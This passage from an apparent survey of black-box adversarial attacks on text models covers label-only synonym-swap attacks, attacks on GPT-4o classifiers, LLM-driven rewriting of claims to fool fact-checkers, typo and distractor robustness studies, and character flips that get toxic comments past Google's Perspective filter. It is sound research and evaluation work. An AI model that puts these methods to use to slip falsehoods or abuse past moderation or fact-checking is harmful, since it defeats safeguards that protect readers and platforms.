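Query counts also depend on the filters, and a low count can simply mean that the filters left few candidates to try. Under one strict set of filters, deletion ranking averaged 29 queries on film-review sentences and fooled BERT on 17.0% of them. TextFooler's own figures for the same kind of sentence are 166 queries and a success rate of about 87%.

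### When the target returns only a label

Without the probabilities, the deletion step stops working. Deleting "contrived" may still lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, but the label changes only below 0.50. A single deletion rarely lowers it that far, so the attacker usually sees the same label whichever word is deleted and can't rank the words.

Label-only attacks get around this by starting with a text that the target already gets wrong. To find one, the attacker replaces words with random synonyms, one after another, until the label flips. The result is usually far from the original. In tests reported in *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), this random start changed 39% of the words in film-review sentences and scored only 18% on a measure of similarity to the original, where identical texts score 100%. From here, though, every query is informative, because the attacker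 can undo some of the changes and check whether the target still gets the text wrong.

HQA-Attack begins by putting original words back. In an invented example, the random start changed five words of the film-review sentence: "characters", "contrived", "situations", "totally" and "reality". The attacker works out, without any queries, which restoration would bring the text closest to the original, and tests that one first. Restoring "characters" and then "reality" leaves the label positive, so both original words stay. Restoring any one of the other three turns the label back to negative, so the attacker leaves them changed and stops. The run takes five queries and ends with the same three replacements as TextFooler.

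The number of queries can grow quickly with the number of changed words, because the order may change after each successful restoration and the attacker may then have to go through the remaining words again. With *n* changed words, the step takes at most n(n + 1)/2 queries, which is 36 for eight words and 3,240 for eighty.

HQA-Attack then tries to improve the remaining replacements. For each one, it tests five random synonyms of the original word and keeps the best that still fools the target. It compares that word offline with five of its neighbours to estimate which direction in the embedding space would bring the sentence closer to the original meaning. Finally, it looks for a synonym in that direction that still fools the target. On film-review sentences, the whole procedure raised similarity from 18% to 75% and cut the share of changed words from 39% to 11%.

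Earlier methods differ mainly in how they make these improvements. The first label-only text attack used a genetic algorithm, which breeds a large population of altered texts and queries the target with each one. In 2022, Ye, Miao and colleagues replaced the population with a single text in *Text Hoaxer*. Their attack, TextHoaxer, randomly nudges the embeddings of the changed words, measures whether similarity to the original rises, and moves the embeddings in the direction that raises it. They call the attack gradient-based because it estimates how similarity changes, though it doesn't use the target's own gradients. LeapAttack, from the same year, also estimates gradients from random samples.

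With 1,000 queries per text against BERT on news items, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words and produced texts with 73.8% similarity to the originals. TextHoaxer changed 15.8% of the words, with 63.2% similarity, and LeapAttack changed 16.1%, with 62.6% similarity. Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial text-analysis services from Google and Alibaba, allowing 350 queries for each of 100 film reviews. Against Google's service, HQA-Attack's texts had a similarity of 81.8%, compared with 76.1% for TextHoaxer, and both attacks changed about 7% of the words. These figures do not measure how often the attacks succeeded.

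### What a label-only success rate measures

All the attacks in the news-item test left BERT with the same accuracy, 2.8%, because they share the random start. The random start alone determines whether an attack succeeds, since the later steps only refine a text that the target already misclassifies. In label-only attacks, the queries mostly serve to bring the text closer to the original.

That explains an otherwise puzzling result from Guo and colleagues, who introduced the LBA attack in 2026 (a different team from the one that introduced GBDA). They ran label-only attacks and TextFooler against BERT at equal budgets, and only TextFooler had access to the probabilities.

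| Texts | Queries allowed | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words changed | LBA: success | LBA: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50 | 13.7% | 11.4% | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| Film-review sentences | 150 | 73.2% | 14.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | 400 | 40.3% | 3.1% | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,000 | 75.0% | 5.4% | 93.3% | 3.7% |

The table compares two search methods, so LBA's apparent advantage doesn't mean that seeing less helps an attacker. An attacker with probabilities could always ignore them and run LBA. TextFooler uses its first queries to rank words, discards candidates that change the meaning too much, and stops as soon as the label flips. LBA first finds a text that the model misclassifies, then uses its remaining queries to make the text read better.

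A random start may also flip the label by changing the text's meaning, in which case the target has made no mistake. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label reviews altered using 100 queries for short reviews and 700 for long ones. The volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of LBA's long reviews but only 70.4% of its short ones. LBA's success rate on short reviews at that budget was 93.6%, so its rate for real adversarial examples is probably nearer two thirds. The older attacks scored lower, and HQA-Attack got 65.2% on the short reviews. HQA-Attack had scored 87.4% on the same kind of text in Liu and colleagues' own human test, but their main experiments allowed 1,000 queries. A tenfold difference in budget could account for much of that gap, though the volunteers and the sampled reviews also differed.

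LBA also works on language models available only through a service. The label-only attacks fooled a model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family on 71.7% of short reviews with 50 queries per review, and on 50.7% of Yelp reviews with 200 queries per review. In each case, LBA changed about a fifth of the words, while the rival attacks changed about a third. Replacing a fifth of the words in a 20-word sentence can easily change its meaning, so the caution about short reviews applies at least as much here.

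### Getting more from each query

The simplest way to save queries is to do more work offline. HQA-Attack computes similarities locally and queries the target only to check whether it still misclassifies a promising text. LBA goes further and screens each candidate before sending it. It proposes a random synonym at one of the changed positions, then scores the candidate on how close and fluent the text is and how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far. LBA usually discards low-scoring candidates without querying the target, but it deliberately lets some through at random so that the search does not settle too early on a few positions. Unlike a greedy search, LBA can revise a word it has already changed.

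An attacker who can see the target's scores can learn more from each query. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayesian optimisation. After each query, the attacker refits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how the target would score untried texts and how uncertain each prediction is. The attacker then queries the text that looks most useful, either because its predicted score is good or because the result would improve later predictions.

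The predictions rest on a rule for how alike two texts are:

K(s, s′) = σ² · ∏ᵢ exp(−1[wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ] / βᵢ).

Each position *i* where the two texts have different words multiplies their likeness by exp(−1/βᵢ), and σ² sets the overall scale. The attacker estimates every βᵢ from past queries. If βᵢ is 10, a change at that position multiplies the likeness by 0.90, so the word hardly matters. If βᵢ is 0.5, the factor is 0.14, and the word matters a great deal. TextFooler estimates each word's importance only once, in a separate round of deletions, whereas Lee and colleagues estimate it from queries the attack already makes and refine the estimate as more results come in.

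Refitting the model to *n* past queries takes time proportional to *n*³, so doubling the number of queries makes each refit about eight times slower. Long texts also have too many possible combinations of edits for the model to learn about. Lee and colleagues therefore cut the text into blocks, work on one block at a time, and fit the model to a selected subset of past queries. They first delete whole blocks to find out which matter. A 230-word review cut into blocks of 40 words would need six such deletions, compared with 230 if each word were deleted separately. Working block by block can miss pairs of edits that are effective only together. Even so, their attack succeeded more often than the earlier methods in every comparison they ran, with fewer queries and fewer changed words. It uses the target's output probabilities throughout, so it doesn't work against a target that returns only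 labels.

### Targets that answer in free text

All these methods assume that the target returns one label from a fixed list. But a large language model asked to classify a text as "sadness", "joy", "love", "anger", "fear" or "surprise" may answer "happy", which is not on the list. Other classifiers return several labels at once, and the number varies with the text. Wang and colleagues built their 2025 attack for such targets.

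The attacker gets the target's labels for 50 texts and runs a clustering program that sorts the texts and labels into three groups, ideally placing "happy", "joy" and "love" together. The attacker then trains a stand-in model, using the groups as a fixed set of labels. With the stand-in, the attacker alters each text, aiming for the group furthest in meaning from the original, and sends the target one or five candidates. This is meant to move the text well past the decision boundary, because a text that only just fools the stand-in often fails to fool the target.

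On short messages labelled by emotion, a single candidate changed GPT-4o's answer 40.8% of the time, and at least one of five changed it 63.7% of the time. The rates for GPT-4.1 were higher, at 50.3% and 75.2%. On film reviews graded on a five-point scale, the rates with five candidates were 56.1% for GPT-4o and 80.7% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI has since replaced both models with stronger ones.

These numbers look better than they should for two reasons. First, the query counts of one and five appear to leave out the 50 queries used to label the training texts. Those 50 are negligible when spread over a thousand inputs, but an attacker with a single text to disguise would need 51 queries for one attempt. Second, any change in the model's answer counts as a success, even changing a review's label from "very negative" to "negative", a distinction people often disagree about.

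When a target returns several labels, Wang and colleagues score an attack by the share of the original labels that disappear. If "joy, surprise, love" becomes "joy", the attack scores two thirds on that text. Against one classifier of emotional messages, the average score was 52.9% with one candidate and 76.3% with five.

They treat translation as an extreme case, with unlimited possible labels. The new method used fewer queries than an earlier attack, TransFool, but did little more damage. Against Google Translate from English to French, one candidate lowered BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a reference translation, by 23%, while TransFool lowered it by 21% with about 18 queries. For English to Chinese, both attacks lowered the score by 41%, TransFool with about 12 queries.

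Having GPT-4o paraphrase each input before classification weakened the attack, but the size of the effect varied. On the emotion messages, the one-candidate success rate fell from 40.8% to 21.4% against GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% against GPT-4.1.

### Letting a language model do the rewriting

A language model can also replace the synonym list. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four automatic fact-checking systems, which search for evidence about a claim and then judge it true or false. The attacker sees only the verdict and may make up to ten attempts per claim. One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and a second reviews the results and revises the first one's instructions. Automatic checks reject rewrites that are clumsy or seem to change the claim's meaning.

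On 500 political statements, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of claims against the Verifact system, 30.4% against the ICL system, and 20.0% against a system built on Perplexity's search model. It reached 97.0% against ClaimBuster, an older system that looks for evidence by matching words. That last figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because ClaimBuster often replied that it had too little information, and Bethany and colleagues counted this as an error.

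They also ran a version with no second model, in which the rewriter's instructions never changed. It succeeded on 35.9%, 20.1% and 14.6% of claims against the three modern systems. In this version, the attacker uses the target's verdicts only to decide when to stop, much as Jia and Liang's AddSent uses the target only to choose among sentences it has already prepared. Adding the second model raised the success rates by between 4 and 10 percentage points, but not all of that gain comes from probing, since the second model also reads the results of the meaning and fluency checks. Most of the attack's strength comes from GPT-4o's ability to reword claims and from having ten attempts.

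None of the four older attacks, which include TextFooler, did better than 3.9% against the modern systems. These attacks need probabilities, so Bethany and colleagues had to run them on a substitute model and test the resulting texts on the modern systems. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the older attacks had both worse access and a narrower range of edits, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone.

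The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read, and often used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". This hedging casts doubt on the results, because a claim that something reportedly happened is weaker than a claim that it happened, and a fact-checker could reasonably judge the two differently. People helped set the thresholds for the similarity checks using separate pairs of claims, but nobody checked the successful rewrites.

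Simplifying each claim before fact-checking reduced the attack's success rate from 40.3% to 20.8% against Verifact and from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL. The test appears to reuse rewrites made against the undefended systems, so an attacker who could also probe the simplifier might succeed more often.

### Where probing breaks down

*TextHacker* (2022) notes that a target could deny access after too many requests in a short period. In its tests against BERT on IMDB reviews, the genetic and particle swarm attacks did far worse than newer methods when limited to 2,000 queries, and only partly closed the gap when allowed more. A query limit therefore hinders attacks that need many queries the most, and may not affect one that needs only ten.

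The price of queries also limits these attacks. Liu and colleagues tested only 100 reviews on the Google and Alibaba services because their budget for the services was limited. At 350 queries per review, three attacks on two services could use 210,000 queries. Bethany and colleagues report that their attack costs $0.30 to $0.50 and takes 45 to 90 seconds per claim. That would hardly deter someone trying to get one important falsehood past a fact-checker, but the cost would add up for someone posting hundreds of thousands of claims.

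Probing can also expose the attacker through the queries it sends. TextFooler sends a 20-word review about 20 times with one word missing, then dozens more times with one word different. Guo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both give the risk of exposure as a reason to use fewer queries, but their experiments count queries without testing a detector, so how much protection a detector would give is still unknown. Whole-sentence rewrites should be harder to spot than TextFooler's near-copies, because most of their wording differs from the original and the attacker sends at most ten.

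Randomness in the target's answers can hide the effect of deleting a word. Suppose a deletion lowers the probability by one percentage point, but the reported probability varies between queries with a standard deviation of two points. Averaging repeated queries reduces the standard deviation by a factor of the square root of their number, so bringing it down to half a point takes 16 queries per text. Ranking the words of a 20-word review would then take 336 queries instead of 21. A label-only attacker may restore a word because the target happened to err on that one query, a mistake that is harder to notice. Guo and colleagues kept two of their three large language models at a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable, which avoids the problem but leaves its effect untested.

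But randomness can also help an attacker who stops at the first error. If a target gets 3% of harmless rewordings wrong by chance, independently of one another, ten attempts will produce at least one error for 26% of texts. Sending each text ten times unchanged would show how much of a ten-attempt success rate comes from chance.

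## Pure-model-agnostic attacks by noise, rules and human writing

An attacker who never sees the target model's answers can't tell which words affect them or when an edit has worked. The attacker instead relies on a belief about how such models fail. This belief may be based on human error, since people mistype and misspell while most training text is fairly clean. It may also be based on a rule of language, such as "not" reversing a request, or on a writer's intuition, as in Jia and Liang's AddOneSent, which adds a sentence that only resembles an answer.

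The attacker makes the same kind of edit to every input, at a strength chosen in advance. The same altered texts can be used against any number of models, but the attacker cannot stop at the smallest edit that works, so the edits are often heavier than necessary.

### Misspelling the input to a translator

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, altered French, German and Czech sentences and had several systems translate them into English. They used four artificial kinds of noise, which they illustrate with the word "noise" itself:

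- Swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside the word ("nosie").
- Middle Random shuffles every letter except the first and last ("nisoe").
- Fully Random shuffles the whole word ("iones").
- Keyboard Typo replaces one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

Swap and Middle Random skip words of fewer than four letters. Otherwise, each kind of noise changes every word.

Belinkov and Bisk also wanted real mistakes, but had no collection of misspelled sentences with reference translations. They therefore built tables of misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories (French), Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing (German), and essays by non-native speakers (Czech). They replaced every word that had an entry in the table with one of its recorded errors, chosen at random. This changed 40% of the words in the German test set.

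The table gives the results for German, in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100.

| System | What it reads | Clean | Swap | Keyboard Typo | Fully Random | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | Words, each built up from its letters | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | Single characters | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | Pieces of words | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

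One wrong letter per word lowered Nematus's translation quality nearly as much as scrambling every word completely, probably because a wrong letter breaks a familiar piece of a word into pieces the system has rarely seen.

Natural errors changed only 40% of the words, while Keyboard Typo changed all of them, which makes natural errors look milder by comparison. Even 40% is far more than most people misspell. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tested the same sort of natural errors at lower rates on a German-to-English transformer. Its score was 34.20 on clean text, 32.73 with errors in 2.4% of words, 27.93 at 9.7% and 12.49 at 39.4%. Training on artificial noise recovered half of the loss at the highest error rate. A carelessly typed message would therefore have lowered this system's score by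 a few points, and the score collapsed only at error rates that an attacker would have to create on purpose.

To check that people could still read the altered text, Belinkov and Bisk gave a native German speaker a paragraph with shuffled middle letters, and the speaker translated it without trouble. The check used only one reader and one paragraph, and it didn't test Fully Random noise. Belinkov and Bisk included that noise for completeness, without evidence that people can read it, so the near-zero scores in the Fully Random column may not reflect adversarial examples.

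A spell-checker only partly restored translation quality in German. Google Translate scored 38.7 on the clean German text, 18.6 on the text with natural errors, and 25.0 after Google's spell-checker had replaced each detected mistake with its first suggestion. In Czech, where one misspelling can have many plausible corrections, the spell-checker lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

The attacker can also be wrong about which mistakes people make. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German misspellings and found that 34% followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out letters. None of their four types of artificial noise directly imitates either kind of mistake, so a system that withstands swapped letters and keyboard slips may still fail on the most common human errors.

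### Seven edits to a support chat

Niu and Bansal attacked systems that write replies. One of their targets was VHRED (Variational Hierarchical Encoder-Decoder), trained on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of a million two-person chats about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system. Five of their edits should leave the reply unchanged:

- Random Swap exchanges neighbouring words, at most one pair for every four words. "I don't want you to go" becomes "I don't want to you go".
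- Stopword Dropout deletes up to eight very common words per turn, as in "Ben ate carrot". It keeps "not", pronouns, verbs and question words, because deleting them usually causes confusion.
- Data-Level Paraphrasing replaces words and phrases using a published database of paraphrases.
- Generative-Level Paraphrasing has a neural network, trained on five million pairs of paraphrases, rewrite the whole utterance.
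- Grammar Errors reverses the corrections that editors made to journal articles, and also puts verbs and nouns in the wrong form.

Two edits should change the model's reply. Add Negation negates the first verb of each utterance. Antonym replaces the first verb, adjective or adverb that has an opposite with that opposite, so "You need to install Ubuntu" becomes "You need to uninstall Ubuntu".

These edits don't use the target model's parameters or outputs, but they do use its vocabulary. Niu and Bansal kept a replacement word only if it was in that vocabulary, because the model would otherwise have read it as a generic unknown word. The definition of a pure-model-agnostic attack allows this, but someone attacking an unfamiliar system would have to guess the vocabulary or do without the filter.

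### Scoring in opposite directions

Niu and Bansal compared each of the model's replies with the human reply in the original chat. Activity F1 measures agreement on technical verbs such as "download", and entity F1 measures agreement on technical nouns such as "root". F1 combines the share of the model's terms that appear in the human reply with the share of the human reply's terms that the model produced. On unaltered chats, VHRED scored 5.94 out of 100 for activities and 3.52 for entities, slightly better than earlier published results for such models. The scores are low partly because a request for help can have many good replies, and each model reply is compared with only one.

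After a paraphrase, the person's original reply still fits, so the attack succeeds if F1 falls. After a negation or an antonym, the original reply should no longer fit. A model that responds to the change should produce a reply less like the original, so the attack succeeds if F1 stays the same.

| Edit | F1 if the attack works | Activity F1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.94 | 3.52 |
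| Random Swap | Falls | 6.10* | 3.42 |
| Stopword Dropout | Falls | 5.49* | 3.44 |
| Data-Level Paraphrasing | Falls | 5.38* | 3.18* |
| Generative-Level Paraphrasing | Falls | 4.25* | 2.48* |
| Grammar Errors | Falls | 5.60* | 3.09* |
| Add Negation | Stays the same | 6.06 | 3.42 |
| Antonym | Stays the same | 5.85 | 3.56 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the unaltered chats. Generated paraphrases did the most harm, cutting both scores by nearly 30%. Random Swap failed as an attack and slightly raised activity F1.

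Neither negation nor antonyms changed either score significantly, and Niu and Bansal conclude that the model ignored the change in meaning. In one example, a helper's "suggest you reinstall grub" became "suggest you don't reinstall grub" (GRUB starts the operating system), and VHRED gave the same reply to both: "I have a Windows XP partition, and I want to install Ubuntu on it."

VHRED's replies did change when a sentence was negated, but about as much as when a few of its words were swapped. Niu and Bansal also measured how similar in meaning the replies were before and after each edit, on a scale where 1 means no change, and found 0.69 for negation and 0.71 for Random Swap. This suggests that the model treated "not" as noise.

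Each group of edits also helps prevent misreading the results of the other. A model that gave the same reply to everything would look perfectly robust on the five tests in which the reply should stay the same, but it would fail the two in which it should change.

### Is the right answer still the right answer?

A pure-model-agnostic attacker has to make sure, without any help from the target model, that the altered text still has the intended correct answer. Querying the model would not settle this, because its answer may be wrong. But an attacker who can query the model can make one small edit at a time and stop at the first error, which tends to keep the text close to an original whose answer is known. Without queries, the attacker applies the full edit everywhere, and an edit that destroys the meaning can still count as a success.

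Niu and Bansal's most damaging attack has this problem. The paraphrasing network turned "download latest compat-wireless and compile" into "download latest and compile", which no longer names the software. It also turned "thanks, any idea on options to fix?" into "you do n't know about options to fix?" Human raters gave 100 such paraphrases an average of 3.26 out of 5, not far below the 3.54 they gave to pairs from the network's own training data. Entity F1 counts technical nouns, so a paraphrase that drops the noun can lower the score even when the model responds well to the input it receives. This probably accounts for some of the 30% drop.

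Replacing a word with its antonym may not reverse the meaning of a sentence. One edit changed "depends on the fs of the sd card" (the file system) to "depends off the fs of the sd card", which is ungrammatical rather than opposite in meaning. A model that keeps its reply has made no error, but the scoring counts it as fooled.

One remedy is to protect the parts of the text that determine the answer. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested language models on questions with simulated typing and speech errors, but added no typing errors to the numbers in the questions. They also had a language model judge whether each altered question kept its meaning, then recalculated the results using only the questions that passed. This made little difference for most edits. For an edit that shortened spoken questions into terse ones, however, the loss fell from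 24.1% of the original accuracy to 14.9%, so over a third of the apparent loss came from questions whose meaning had probably changed.

Whether an attack spares the numbers matters a great deal in arithmetic. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped characters in 10% of the words in problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, without sparing the numbers. Across four open-weight models, 77% of correct answers became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. Zhu and colleagues point out that a number appears only once and the model can't recover it from the surrounding text. But changing a number also changes the question. If a swap turns 48 apples into 84, the result is not an adversarial example, because the right answer is different and a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong.

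Paraphrases need more checking because any word may change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the questions matched in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

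This work is careful, but up to 8% of pairs remain in dispute, which is larger than many of the effects such studies measure. Faghih and colleagues repeated the validation with several stricter judges and reached the same conclusions.

### Typing errors and current models

Belinkov and Bisk's main finding no longer holds for the best translators. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, repeated the letter-swap test on newer systems. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic metric. All the systems scored between 84 and 90 on clean text, and Peters and Martins estimated how many points each would lose if every word contained an error.

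| German-to-English system | Clean score | Loss from letter swaps | Loss from neighbouring keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS, trained on this language pair alone | 88.24 | 65.80 | 64.46 |
| NLLB, trained on 202 languages | 89.31 | 18.20 | 20.17 |
| Tower, a language model adapted for translation | 89.62 | 28.54 | 29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.64 | 4.36 | 9.17 |

The systems score less than two points apart on clean text. When every word contains a swap, the old kind of system collapses, while GPT-3.5 loses about four points. Peters and Martins report that none of the open models they tested was trained specifically for robustness. Size and multilingual training don't fully explain the improvement, because two multilingual systems of similar size, NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters and M2M with 1.2 billion, reacted very differently to swaps when translating between English and French. M2M, the older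 one, did nearly as badly as OPUS.

Typing errors can still lower current models' accuracy on reasoning tasks, though the size of the effect is in dispute. In August 2026, Hu and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths, programming and multiple-choice questions. The loss ranged from 0.9% of the original accuracy, when two words ran together, to 5.9%, when a random letter replaced the right one. In two of the models, accuracy barely changed until about 12% of words contained an error. Once every word did, it fell by 30 to 40 percentage points on GSM8K. Three errors in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one error in each of 50%, presumably because a word with one wrong letter is easier to guess than a word with three.

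Zhu and colleagues, also in August 2026, reported much larger losses with errors in 10% of words. These are average accuracies over four tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic:

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
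| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

The studies probably disagree in part because they treated numbers differently. Zhu and colleagues' letter swaps cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. Hu and colleagues found the same error rate nearly harmless with the numbers protected. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 95% to 79% on GSM8K under letter swaps but lost nothing on yes/no questions about a passage, where numbers seldom decide the answer. Changes to numbers can't explain all of the loss, though, since a third of correct answers on GSM8K became wrong even when the swaps missed every number. The smaller models also lost heavily on common-sense questions.

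The two studies also have conflicting results on reasoning. Hu and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering recovered almost all the accuracy lost to typing errors. In Zhu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard errors with reasoning on and 9.3 with it off. They used only 100 questions per test for the GPT models, so chance could explain much of that gap. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4's largest loss on any one test was 23 points, on a test of choosing how a text continues. Unprotected numbers are unlikely to explain that loss.

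Results in other languages follow a similar pattern. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that 10% noise hardly affected Qwen models when they judged whether one statement follows from another. Their accuracy on maths problems in several languages fell from around 40% to around 27%, but only at 70% noise. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), every kind of Japanese typing error except conversion to full-width characters lowered average accuracy below the initial 60.9%. Models could still answer questions containing some badly garbled words, such as "た n h" for "tanh".

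### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing questions lowers average scores a little. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical tests, and accuracy typically changed by zero to five percentage points. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on GSM8K and from 38.3% to 37.4% on a test of obscure facts. A few models did slightly better on the paraphrases of some tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most of 34 models lost accuracy on reworded benchmark questions.

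Some of that loss may occur because models saw the original questions during training, rather than because they understand poorly. Having seen a question inflates a model's score on that wording, and rewording removes that unfair advantage. The 2025 study looked for a sign of this by checking whether more models lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. It found a tendency in that direction, but not a statistically significant one.

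Individual answers changed much more than the averages did, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Depending on the model and test, the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong after rewording, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting answers. Part of this is ordinary instability. When Hu and colleagues ran the same unaltered questions twice, at settings meant to remove randomness, 7.5% of the answers still switched between right and wrong. If Faghih and colleagues' models were about as unstable, this would explain less than half of the 23%.

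Rewording questions is a weak attack for a pure-model-agnostic attacker. Many questions have some wording that produces an error, but the attacker can't tell which wording it is without seeing the model's answers. An attacker who could read the answers would try several wordings and keep one that produces an error.

### Adding something irrelevant

Extra words that carry no content are mostly harmless. Adding "um" and "you know" to questions lowered the scores of the four open models Zhu and colleagues tested by at most about two percentage points, and those of the five models Hu and colleagues tested by 2.6 points on average. Extra sentences that look relevant do more harm. Jia and Liang exploited this weakness in 2017, and it has persisted much more than the weakness to misspellings.

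In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem came in two versions, one with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but was not needed to solve it. Each model answered every version several times. The passage lowered the probability of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% without it. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by 27.3 points in one case, and barely changed for the remaining model. The models also rated the problems with the added passage as slightly easier, but the difference was only marginally significant.

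The correct answer should hold for both versions of a problem, because they share a worked solution and the passage changes none of the quantities in it. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so they don't end up in training data, which means other researchers have to ask for them before they can check this.

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for the 17 models that reason by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for the five with no reasoning mode. The losses are too close to tell apart in percentage points, but the reasoning models lost 17% of the answers they originally got right and the others lost 31%, so the conclusion depends partly on the choice of measure. The second group has too few models to be confident in either reading.

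*DAGGER* (2026) found a clearer difference between models on Bangla maths problems with distracting details added. Models built for reasoning lost between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points of accuracy, while models that received worked examples and wrote out their steps lost up to 40.7. The largest loss was in a small Qwen 2.5 model, which fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. The most damaging distractors gave quantities belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the problem. An attacker must understand the problem to write one, but doesn't need access to the model.

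## Attacks computed on a stand-in model and transferred

An attacker who can't see the target model's answers can still write text that fools a stand-in model, then send it to the target in the hope that the target makes the same mistake. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) study this procedure on image classifiers, under the strict condition that the attacker sends the target no queries while generating the attack.

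Under that condition, the altered text reaches the target without having been tested on it, as a typing error or a distracting sentence does, but the attacker has tested it on the stand-in. Someone who adds noise to the review sentence about "impossibly contrived situations" changes words at a preset rate, without knowing that "contrived" matters more than "characters". With a stand-in, the attacker can delete each word in turn, see which deletion harms the stand-in's prediction most, and try every synonym of "contrived". None of this requires querying the target, because the stand-in runs on the attacker's own computer. The search is as well informed as a model-aware attack, but about the stand-in rather than the target. If the target relies more on "estranged", the attacker has used the permitted edits on the wrong words.

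Knowing when to stop editing is also harder, because the stand-in may switch to "positive" after two replacements when the target would need four. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by choosing edits that push the text towards the group of labels furthest from the original, but their attack still stops once the stand-in's output changes.

An attack can stay pure-model-agnostic if the stand-in is trained on independent data. Training the stand-in on the target's answers makes the attack half-model-agnostic, even if the attacker later sends only one text per input and ignores the reply, because the stand-in's parameters were learned from those answers.

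### Stand-ins trained without the target

Training an independent stand-in takes labelled data. Papernot and colleagues considered this a serious obstacle in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, because many classifiers learn from tens of thousands of labelled examples. It is a smaller obstacle for common text tasks such as sorting news or judging reviews, where anyone can download the data and often a trained model too.

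Early results on images were modest. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), an earlier team used several independently trained stand-ins to attack the image service Clarifai. Only 18% of the images meant to produce a particular wrong label did so. The 2018 paper's own attack, which queried its target many times, succeeded at least 94% of the time. Awad and colleagues found that image models trained on adversarial examples make better stand-ins than ordinary ones. Images altered using these stand-ins cut ordinary targets' accuracy to 26.6% on average, compared with 32.9% for images made on ordinary stand-ins.

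Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, used an independent stand-in to attack a text service. They trained the stand-in, a toxic-comment classifier, on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had released. They then ran HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose character flips, on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave each one less than a 15% probability of being toxic.

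Gil and colleagues used these texts to train a second network, DistFlip, instead of sending them to the service. Each attack is a series of single-letter flips, so each step provides a training example that pairs a comment with the position of the next letter to change and the letter to put there. DistFlip was trained on tens of thousands of these pairs. Given a comment, it predicts, without computing a gradient, the flip that HotFlip would make. The best version needed about as many flips as HotFlip's beam search and was 19 to 39 times faster.

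Gil and colleagues tested DistFlip on Google's Perspective service, which scores comments for toxicity. A score above 0.7 counts as toxic, below 0.3 as non-toxic, and anything between as uncertain. For each of 136 toxic comments, DistFlip changed letters until their own classifier put the probability of toxicity below 0.5, which took 5.0 changes on average. Perspective's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the toxic label. In one example, "This article sucks" became "This article xuxks" and the score fell from 0.93 to 0.22.

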